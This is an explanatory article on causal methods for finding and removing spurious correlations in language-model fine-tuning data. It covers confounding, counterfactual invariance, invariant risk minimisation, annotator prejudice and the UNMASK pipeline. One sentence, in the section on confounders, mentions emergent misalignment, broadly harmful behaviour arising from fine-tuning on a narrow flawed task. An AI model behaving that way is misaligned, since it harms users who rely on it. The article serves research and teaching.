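# Causal methods for removing spurious correlations from language model fine-tuning data

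## Correlation and causal effect in text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers adapt it to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of that job. These examples usually also contain patterns that correlate with the right answer but don't determine it. In a set of moderated comments, the abusive ones may mention a certain religion or sexual identity more often than the harmless ones. Good answers in a set of rated answers may happen to use bullet points. A model can learn to detect the mention or the bullet points instead of the abuse or the quality, and it then makes errors on texts where one appears without the other. To prevent those errors, causal methods for removing spurious correlations estimate how the right answer would change if someone changed only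 one attribute of a text, such as a word, the format or the tone. They then use the estimate to correct the training.

### Three ways to fine-tune a model

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large general collection, from post-training, which then shapes its behaviour. Fine-tuning is part of post-training. In every form of fine-tuning, the model repeatedly makes predictions, a loss function scores how wrong they are, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's numerical weights to lower the score. The forms differ in what the model has to predict.

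A classifier predicts a label, such as toxic or not toxic. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), on detecting AI-written text in Turkish news, follows the standard recipe. It adds one small layer on top of the pretrained network, which turns a 768-number summary of the text into probabilities for two classes, and then updates the layer and the network together on labelled examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so that a confident mistake costs a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares such an added layer with training a large generative model to write out the label as text. ("Causal" in that title means only that the model reads from left to right. It has nothing to do with causal inference.)

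Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on examples of good answers. It uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, except that prompt tokens are excluded from the loss (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The loss includes every token of the answer, so the model learns layout and tone along with content.

Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, $x$, with a note of which one a person chose. A reward model $r$ gives each answer a score, and training fits the scores so that

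$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then learns, by reinforcement learning, to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and updates the language model from the pairs themselves. Either way, anything that chosen answers have more often than rejected ones can raise the score.

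### Why minimising loss rewards any predictive attribute

None of these losses refers to causes, and an invented example shows the consequence. Of 1,000 comments on a forum, 200 contain an insult. An identity word occurs in 160 of the insulting comments and in 240 of the other 800. With or without the word, 90% of insulting comments are toxic, compared with 5% of the others.

| | With the word | Without the word |
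|---|---|---|
| Insulting comments | 160, of which 144 toxic (90%) | 40, of which 36 toxic (90%) |
| Other comments | 240, of which 12 toxic (5%) | 560, of which 28 toxic (5%) |
| All comments | 400, of which 156 toxic (39%) | 600, of which 64 toxic (10.7%) |

The word makes no difference within either of the first two rows. The gap of 28.3 percentage points in the bottom row arises because insults make up 40% of the comments with the word and under 7% of those without it.

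A classifier can use that gap to reduce its loss. With no information about a comment, the best prediction is the overall toxicity rate of 22%, which gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.527. Using only the word, and predicting 39% when it is present and 10.7% when it is absent, reduces the loss to 0.471. Using only whether the comment contains an insult reduces it to 0.224, and adding the word then gives no further reduction. But real classifiers miss some insults. Suppose this one detects half of them, regardless of whether the word is present, and misses the sarcastic and misspelt ones. Among the 900 comments in which it detects no insult, 26% of those with the word are toxic, compared with 8% of those without it. The word therefore still reduces the loss, because it is correlated with the insults that the classifier missed.

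A model may rely on a shortcut even when it can recognise the right feature perfectly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 input features. One feature equalled the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label about 90% of the time but was ten times larger in scale, and the rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right, yet scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes with a given margin. This favours the shortcut, because a large-scale feature needs only a small weight, and the classifier can use the noise features to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues chose the factor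 of ten to mimic the finding that networks tend to learn shortcuts first, and their labels are cleaner than those on the forum. Their theorem therefore does not transfer directly, but it does mean that a model cannot be counted on to drop a useless attribute once it has a better one.

The same thing happens in language models. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, fine-tuned six open-weight models to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. One gender made up 95% of one occupation and 5% of the other in the training data, and the test set reversed this pairing. They measured how often a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. The models averaged 0.762 before fine-tuning and 0.271 afterwards, or 0.378 when only the label counted towards the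 loss. Fine-tuning on balanced data gave about 0.94. On their other task, grading maths solutions with a user's opinion attached, the fine-tuned models did worse, at 0.062 and 0.077, but this is weaker evidence about fine-tuning because the models scored only 0.113 before it.

Spurious correlations can also affect models that generate text. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant patterns to data for supervised fine-tuning and two preference methods. One such pattern was a date that appears in correct answers but not in incorrect ones. Raising the affected share of the data from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but in some maths settings accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Accuracy can miss the effect of these patterns, because a model can add needless dates to answers that are still correct.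 How narrow the data are probably matters too. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on a limited domain generally introduces strong spurious correlations along with new knowledge.

### From association to effect

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, observed that standard statistical learning has no concept that separates spurious associations from genuine ones, but causality does. They attribute spurious associations to confounding and genuine ones to a direct or indirect causal path. A confounder is a common cause of the attribute and the label. On the invented forum, the confounder is the writer's hostility. Hostile writers insult people more, which makes their comments toxic, and they also use the identity word more.

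The way a dataset was assembled can also be the confounder. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) describe a classifier that reads diagnoses from patient records pooled across hospitals. The hospitals differ both in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so boilerplate text predicts the diagnosis in the pooled records but not in records from a new hospital. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) treat the data curator's intent as the confounder. They use it to explain emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task. They argue that a training update cannot separate the part of the signal that teaches the task from the part that only accompanies it.

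A spurious correlation, then, is an association between an attribute and a label that does not come from the attribute's effect on the label and that can fail in new data. The failure is easy to produce on the forum. Let the word move to 20 of the insulting comments and 400 of the others, and change nothing else. Comments with the word are now toxic 9% of the time and comments without it 31%, so the correlation has turned round although every comment still earns its label in the same way. (Usage is not settled. Many researchers speak of "shortcuts", and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of one.)

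An intervention sets an attribute to a chosen value and leaves unchanged everything that does not depend on it. $P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{word})$ is the share of comments containing the word that are toxic. $P(\text{toxic} \mid do(\text{word}))$ is the share of comments that would be toxic if someone put the word into every comment. The *do* notation comes from causal modelling, a field that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces to the 1920s and the work of the biologist Sewall Wright. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, *do* corresponds to deleting all the arrows that point into the attribute (Hitchcock 2018, *Supplement to Causal Models*), so the writer's hostility no longer affects whether the word appears.

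An intervention on a single comment produces a counterfactual text, a version in which one attribute has changed and, ideally, nothing else has. Deciding what should stay the same can be hard. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the writer's location also shaped the content.

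Write $Y(1)$ for the label that a comment would get with the word and $Y(0)$ for the label it would get without. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

Nobody ever observes both labels for the same original comment. One way round this is to write the counterfactual version and have people label it. The other is to adjust for the confounding statistically, using the comments that already exist:

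$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)] = \sum_x P(X = x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, T = a].$$

Here $T$ records whether the word is present, $a$ is 1 or 0, and $X$ is whatever the analyst adjusts for. On the forum $X$ is the presence of an insult, which is enough because hostility affects the label only through the insult. The calculation goes like this:

1. Split the comments by $X$, into 200 insulting ones and 800 others.
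2. Find the toxicity rate with and without the word inside each group: 90% and 90% among the insulting comments, 5% and 5% among the others.
3. Weight each group by its share of all comments, 20% and 80%. With the word, this gives 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. Without the word, the sum is the same, 0.22.
4. Subtract. The ATE is zero.

The raw comparison is misleading because its two percentages weight insulting and other comments differently. The 39% is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05, where 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of insulting and other comments among those containing the word. The 10.7% uses the shares among comments without the word, which are different.

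Feder and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for the adjusted figure to be a causal effect. First, the attribute must be one well-defined thing, since two uses of a word with different consequences do not have a single effect. Second, the analyst must have measured all the confounding. Third, there must be overlap, meaning that every kind of text can occur both with and without the attribute. The forum data meet this third condition, because the word appears in 80% of insulting comments and 30% of the others. If all 200 insulting comments had contained the word, the cell in step 2 for insulting comments without it would be empty. If only two had lacked it, the estimate for insulting comments, which make up a fifth of the forum, would rest on those two.

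In text, meeting one of the last two requirements makes the other harder to meet. If the analyst adjusts for the output of the earlier insult detector, which misses some insults, instead of for the insults themselves, the formula gives an effect of 16.5 points when the true effect is zero, because the missed insults are still correlated with the word. The natural remedy is to adjust for a more detailed description of each comment. But a detailed enough description reveals whether the comment contains the word, and then no comparable comments without the word remain.

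### Effect on the label and effect on the model

The effects above are on the label, meaning how much changing the attribute would change the correct or annotated answer. The effect on the model is how much the same change would alter a trained model's output, $f(x)$. It is the average of $f(x_{\text{with}}) - f(x_{\text{without}})$ over pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute.

The effect on the model is much easier to measure than the effect on the label. Feder and colleagues point out that the causal system here is the predictor itself, so an experimenter who has both versions of a text can run the model on each and see both outcomes. Matton and colleagues do this by changing only the gender in a biography, or only the user's stated opinion, and recording how much the model's log-odds change. Estimating the effect on the label requires either new human judgements or the assumptions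 behind the adjustment.

Removing a spurious correlation means bringing the effect on the model into line with the effect on the label. The forum classifier that sees only the word has an effect of 28.3 points where the label has none, and the cost falls on the 244 harmless comments that contain the word, each of which it rates 39% likely to be toxic. There the target is zero. For other attributes it is not. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, discuss the review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". In their Kindle reviews both "free" and "boring" go with negative ratings, but only "boring" makes this one negative. A classifier that ignored "free" would be an improvement, and one that ignored "boring" would be broken. Or take a slur that really raises the chance of toxicity by 30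 points, in a model that reacts by 50. The correction is 20 points, and forcing the model's response to zero would replace one error with a larger one. (Averages can also hide things: a word that raises toxicity in one community and lowers it in another may have an ATE near zero, which is why analysts sometimes estimate effects by subgroup.)

### From a definition to a procedure

By the late 2010s researchers had catalogued many such correlations without agreeing on what made them spurious. In datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, for example, negation words were correlated with contradiction because of how crowd workers had written the sentences. In 2019 Kaushik and colleagues defined spuriousness in causal terms and applied the definition by having people edit texts until the label changed. Wang and Culotta applied the idea to single words in 2020. They called a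 word a causal feature of a document if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label, and they searched for such words automatically. The 2021 survey by Feder and colleagues connected this work to older statistical work, which makes explicit assumptions about confounding and overlap. Most applications at that point were classifiers, and most of the work on reward models and text generators is more recent.

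In the resulting procedure, practitioners first decide which correlations should be removed, because no calculation can settle whether annotators were right to react to a word. They then look for attributes the model may be relying on and test whether it does. They estimate each attribute's causal effect on the label by editing texts or by adjusting for the rest of the text. They then change the training data, the loss or the gradient to move the attribute's effect on the model's output towards that estimate. Finally, they test the fine-tuned model on texts where the original correlation does not hold.

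## Deciding which correlations to remove

Training data cannot show on their own which of their correlations are spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, demonstrated this with a label and two yes-or-no attributes, A and B. A matches the label in 75% of the examples and B in 85%. The examples come in equal parts from two sources, but nobody recorded which example came from which. Two different histories fit these data:

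- A determines the label, apart from 25% noise. B is a by-product of the label, and matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- B determines the label, apart from 15% noise. A is the by-product, and matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

Each combination of A, B and the label is exactly as frequent under one history as under the other, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. A model that relies on B has learned the task if B determines the label, but it has learned a shortcut if A determines the label. Lin and colleagues proved that such a rival history exists for pooled data in general. They also built both histories from coloured handwritten digits, using test images in which the by-product matched the label only 10% of the time. A method that infers the sources itself scored 67.2% when the digit's shape determined the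 label and 17.8% when its colour did. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1% respectively.

Knowing the sources helps. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a model when the best final step from its features to the label differs between sources, and with the true sources it scored 66.4% and 84.7% on the same digits. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in three text datasets and trained a single layer on top of a frozen language model. When the shortcut reversed at test time, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data that resembled the training set. But when the shortcut was equally strong in both sources, IRM had nothing to work with and behaved like ordinary training. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always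 Learnable?*, reached the same limit in theory: if the sources do not differ in the right way, even unlimited data may not identify the stable attributes. (They also constructed cases in which the answer is identifiable but, under a hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can find it.)

Someone also has to choose the sources. In earlier experiments that Grunenwald and colleagues review, IRM helped little when researchers used a dataset's natural genres as sources, and more when they built sources that differed in a bias they already knew about. So the practitioner needs outside knowledge either way, most usefully about how the texts and labels were produced.

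### Which came first, the text or the label

A causal graph can record that knowledge. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes three structures that matter for text.

In text-first data, the text causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. An analyst may want a model that predicts those votes regardless of whether the review is positive or negative. Sentiment and votes can still correlate through a common cause, such as the type of product. People who review books may be more positive, and people who buy books may be more willing to vote a review helpful.

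In label-first data, the label causes the text. For example, a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. The film's genre also affects the text, so a review of a comedy may mention Adam Sandler. If fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do, his name will predict a high rating.

With selection, the label and the attribute both affect whether an example enters the dataset. Suppose a collection includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, then horror correlates with high ratings in the collection, even if genre and quality are unrelated among all films. Selection can affect both text-first and label-first data.

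*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) recommends finding the causal direction by asking whether the input or the output existed first, and whether someone produced one in response to the other. The order can differ between datasets for the same task. In the question-answering dataset SQuAD, annotators wrote questions about a given piece of text, so the answer came first. Natural Questions was built from search queries, so the question came first.

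Researchers disagree about whether the text or the label comes first even in familiar data such as reviews. Jin and colleagues list review sentiment as a label-first task. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, model film reviews as text-first, with annotators inferring the label from the finished text. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, distinguish that case from one in which reviewers consider their own text before rating. A single dataset may well mix these processes. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to sort reviews after the fact. They counted a review as text-first if its rating was closer to the average sentiment of all its sentences, and as label-first if the rating was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. By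 that rule, 56% of the Yelp reviews, 54% of the Amazon reviews and 39% of the app reviews were text-first. This sorting is an educated guess, because nobody asked the reviewers which came first. It is much easier to record the order when collecting the data.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues use the graphs to make precise what it means for a model to ignore an attribute. Let $Z$ be the attribute and $X(z)$ the text as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$ and all else fixed. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

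$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'.$$

In the invented forum from the previous section, a classifier that looks only for insults is invariant to the identity word. Checking this directly requires two versions of each text that differ only in the identity word, but analysts usually have only one. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that an invariant model must satisfy in ordinary data. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and $Y$ is the label.

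| How the data arose | What an invariant model satisfies |
|---|---|
| Text first, with a common cause linking attribute and label | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Label first | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Text first, with selection (and no common cause) linking them | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The condition $f(X) \perp Z$ means that the model's outputs have the same distribution with and without the attribute. The condition $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ requires this only among texts with the same label. (The selection row also assumes that the text has nothing more to add about the label once one knows $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence.)

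An invented example shows why the two conditions conflict. In a label-first dataset, 70% of romantic comedy reviews and 30% of horror reviews are labeled "good". A model uses only the words of praise, and it predicts "good" for 90% of the good reviews and 10% of the bad ones, whatever the genre. The model is invariant to genre and meets the label-first condition, but it predicts "good" for 66% of the comedy reviews and 34% of the horror reviews. To close that gap, the model would have to ignore the praise or be less likely to predict "good" from the same praise in a comedy review, which would make its predictions depend on genre.

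The opposite mistake is possible with the helpfulness votes. If half of positive reviews and half of negative reviews are detailed, a model that rates reviews only on detail will correctly rate the two groups alike. Suppose readers find 80% of detailed positive reviews helpful, 60% of detailed negative ones, 40% of brief positive ones and 20% of brief negative ones, and the 20-point advantage of positive reviews comes from the common cause. Among the helpful reviews, 67% of the positive ones but 75% of the negative ones are detailed, so the model's ratings of the two groups differ. A penalty based on the label-first condition would therefore penalize the model even though its ratings don't depend on whether a review is positive or negative.

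Veitch and colleagues tested such penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, on Amazon reviews. They added to the loss a measure of how far the model's outputs were from satisfying one of the two conditions. One task was to predict whether a product had the "Clothing" tag, which is label-first because the type of product shapes the review. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews, which should not affect the tag. The matching penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps, while the mismatched one made it more sensitive than it was with no penalty. On MNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers received a sentence and a label and wrote a second sentence to fit, the matching penalty greatly raised accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model was least accurate. The mismatched penalty did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning.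 The conflict between the conditions is mathematical, so it also applies to newer and larger models.

A classifier can meet the right condition without being invariant, because the condition constrains whole distributions rather than the score of each text. The graphs also assume that the parts of the text that the attribute does not influence are independent of it. This is false on the forum, where hostile writers use both the insults and the identity word. A classifier that uses only insults therefore still gives comments with the word higher scores on average, which violates $f(X) \perp Z$. Among toxic comments, 92% of those with the word contain an insult, against 56% of those without it, so the classifier also violates the other condition. Either penalty would damage this classifier, even though it already ignores the word. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their procedure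 discards more information than it needs to. It is safer to compare comments within the insulting and non-insulting groups, or to edit the word itself.

### Is every informative word spurious?

Most researchers do not begin from a causal graph. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded an initial sample of 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a human would use, or could do harm. One of these objections can apply to a correlation when another does not. For example, the brightness of the night predicts the tide because the moon's phase drives both. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and a forecaster could use it.

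Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should be informative by itself, so every correlation between one word and the label is spurious. With two labels, $P(y \mid x_i)$ should be 0.5 for every word $x_i$. In their example, the word "amazing" predicts positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or sarcastic, and works out the sentiment from the whole review.

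They model how data come to violate this rule. A writer thinks of examples from a balanced distribution, but whenever an example pairs a given word with the negative label, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and thinks of another. The share of examples with that word that are positive is then $1/(2-r)$. If the writer discards half of the negative examples with the word, the share is two thirds, however much data the writer produces.

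Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that this argument depends on the goal, because someone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately has good reason to use "amazing". The argument is less convincing as a general definition of "spurious". Eisenstein (2022) explains why in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using a toy grammar in which reviewers praise pizza more often than sushi. If 75% of the sentences containing "pizza" are positive, the word is informative, but changing it to "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any sentence.

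A dataset can also pass Gardner and colleagues' test and still let a model learn the wrong thing. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) describe a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Replacing "very" with "not" always reverses the label, but the dataset passes the test because each word occurs equally often with both labels and so no single word is informative. A model could still memorise the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. If the pairs of words were balanced across the labels as well, the model would have nothing to learn.

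Eisenstein concludes that practitioners should focus on attributes that help predict the label but could be changed without changing it. Word counts can show whether an attribute is predictive, but judging whether changing it would change the label requires knowledge of the task. For example, one has to know that swapping one actor for another does not alter what a reviewer thought of a film.

That leaves words like "not", which do change the label but which models often misuse. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe them with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the attribute and the label would lose the label if someone replaced the attribute. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if someone added the attribute. A director's name in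 a film review scores low on both. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction between two sentences, but it is rarely sufficient. (Since Joshi and colleagues call any attribute spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, nearly every word is somewhat spurious in their terms, and necessity does the practical work.)

They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on MNLI with two such attributes: an irrelevant "!!" that they had added themselves, and the word overlap between the two sentences, which is often necessary for one to follow from the other. They then erased each attribute from the model's internal representation, step by step. Erasing the "!!" hardly changed accuracy, but erasing the overlap reduced it sharply. A model has to identify which words the two sentences share before it can judge how the remaining words affect the answer, so erasing the overlap also removed information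 that the task requires.

### When annotators are prejudiced

So far the test has been whether changing an attribute changes the label. This test fails when the recorded label is unfair. Suppose the forum's annotators mark 15% of the non-insulting comments with the identity word as toxic, when only 5% deserve it. Adjusting for insults now gives the word an average effect of 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. That estimate is accurate because the word did change the annotators' answers, but a model that matched it would reproduce their prejudice.

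Bansal and Sharma's method trains a classifier towards a chosen effect for each attribute, and they recommend setting that effect to zero in such cases, regardless of the data. The reason for removing the correlation is then fairness rather than causality, and practitioners should expect accuracy to fall when measured against the same annotators' labels.

The statistical conditions above cannot determine which correlations to remove. Veitch and colleagues point out that when $Z$ is a protected attribute such as race, $f(X) \perp Z$ is the fairness criterion called demographic parity, and $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ is equalised odds. But a model that copied the prejudiced labels perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, because its output would be the same for every comment with the same recorded label. The dataset doesn't show whether a word is actually offensive or only offended the annotators.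 Determining this requires a written standard for the correct label, and preferably new labels from people who apply it.

### Removing, matching or leaving alone

**Removing the effect** is appropriate when changing the attribute would not change the correct label, or would change the recorded label only through prejudice. This applies to the identity word on the forum and to a director's name in a film review. Removal can still lower accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues added Morgan Freeman's name to mostly positive reviews and Adam Sandler's to mostly negative ones, then trained a sentiment classifier on them. A strong IRM penalty raised accuracy on reviews with the misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on reviews with no added name from 75.9% to 71.6%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often misleading cases will occur and who is harmed by the errors.

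**Matching an estimated effect** is appropriate when the attribute deserves some weight but the model gives it too much or too little. Film reviewers, for example, often write a score such as "8/10" into the text. Bansal and Sharma observe that the score can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is negative, but helps when the rest is ambiguous. The aim is for a change in the score to move the prediction by the same amount as it would move an annotator's judgement. This target makes sense only for text-first labels. If the label is the opinion the reviewer already held before writing, editing the score cannot change the label, even though the score is excellent evidence of that opinion. Getting a target for label-first data would require showing edited reviews to new annotators.

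An attribute is better **left alone** when its effect on the label depends on the words around it, as with negation. Even matching would fail in this case. In the four-phrase dataset, replacing "very" with "not" turns a positive phrase negative as often as the reverse, so the average effect is zero, and a model trained to match it could learn to ignore "not". Adding examples of the combinations the model gets wrong, such as double negatives, is a better remedy. An attribute that has no effect on the label can also stay if the correlation is stable and mistakes do little harm. For example, Veitch and colleagues consider using a film's genre to predict its rating reasonable in some applications but not in others.

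## Finding candidate attributes and testing whether a model relies on them

Practitioners have to identify an attribute before they can decide whether to remove its effect, match on it or leave it alone. They can find candidates in the training data, but an attribute that predicts the label well may still have little influence on the model.

### Word counts, saliency scores and second datasets

Counting words is the simplest way to list suspects. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, did this for MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI. In both, a model reads a first sentence (the premise) and decides whether a second (the hypothesis) follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which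 compares how often a word $w$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}.$$

Besides negation words, the top words for contradiction included "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo caption, and "cat", probably because many captions were about dogs. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 67% of SNLI and 54% of MNLI right, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

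Saliency scores instead use the trained model to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) computed these scores from BERT's attention weights, then looked for words that mattered in one dataset but not in another for the same task. "Spielberg" may help with film reviews but not with restaurant reviews, whereas "great" helps with both. This comparison would also flag "delicious", which is a legitimate sign of a positive restaurant review, so they replaced each flagged word with synonyms and kept it as a candidate only if accuracy changed. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

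Neither step is very dependable. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) found that saliency methods' results depend on how they are configured, and that some configurations researchers had dismissed exposed word shortcuts better than the recommended ones. Testing on a second dataset helps only if that dataset lacks the shortcut, and datasets that crowd workers wrote under similar instructions often share shortcuts.

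### A correlation the model could use, but may not

Gururangan and colleagues also tested three full models on the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier had got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). One model scored 92.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 69.4% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the artefacts, but the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons.

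Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran a more direct test. They chose examples that a model could probably solve from word patterns or from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer. For five of the six possible label changes in SNLI, RoBERTa trained on the ordinary data gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases. For changes from neutral to entailment, it did so in 42%. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input sometimes rely on only part of it, depending on the task and the data. A correlation in the data is therefore a reason to test whether a model relies on it, and the test has to be repeated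 for each new model.

### How UNMASK works

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search and the test. The procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. One such line checks whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. On MNLI this produced 625 candidates.
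2. The software merges duplicates, first by comparing descriptions and later by also comparing which examples the patterns match. In between, another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against its description, and GPT-4o repairs the errors. This left 172 candidates.
3. The software runs every pattern on every example. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising each association with a label would be if it were due to chance, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of false discoveries across hundreds of such tests. Survivors must pass again on a held-out 30% of the examples. They must also have an odds ratio (the odds of the label with the attribute, divided by the odds without it) of at least 1.5. The ten highest-scoring attributes go forward, after another merging of those that tend to occur together.
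4. A screen looks at examples that have the attribute but not the label it predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that label more often than it does for examples without the attribute, the attribute stays in.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the attribute while keeping the correct label. The Python line confirms that the attribute has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the intended answer. Failed edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
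6. The software estimates the attribute's effect on the model, with the sign reversed because the edits take the attribute away: the probability of the predicted label after each edit minus the probability before it. The attribute counts as confirmed if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives $p < 0.01$.

The invented forum shows why the last two steps are needed. The identity word there has no effect on toxicity, but it would pass step 3 because its odds ratio is 5.4. Insults would also pass, with an odds ratio of 171. The screen would not help much either. A classifier that responds only to insults would wrongly flag 6.6% of the harmless comments with the identity word and 0.7% of those without it, because insults are more common in the harmless comments that contain the word. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on MNLI and on a toxicity dataset, the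 screen removed none of the ten attributes for either classifier.

Editing avoids this problem because each text is compared with an edited version of itself. In one MNLI example, the premise says that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies it "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the wording to call the style "unknown" and dropped the word "all" from the premise. These edits removed four of the listed attributes, but the sentences still contradict each other.

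### What the edits showed on MNLI

On MNLI, the edits confirmed nine of the ten attributes for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the verdicts agreed across three training runs of each. Some examples:

| Attribute | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average shift in BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
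| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT only |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none", in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

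A high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite as evidence, is weak support for this. The average shift in BERT was about as large as for some of the confirmed attributes. With only 27 distinct pairs available, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, by their own calculation, so this attribute is better described as undecided. RoBERTa provides better evidence, because it hardly responded to three attributes that predict contradiction in its training data and that BERT did respond to.

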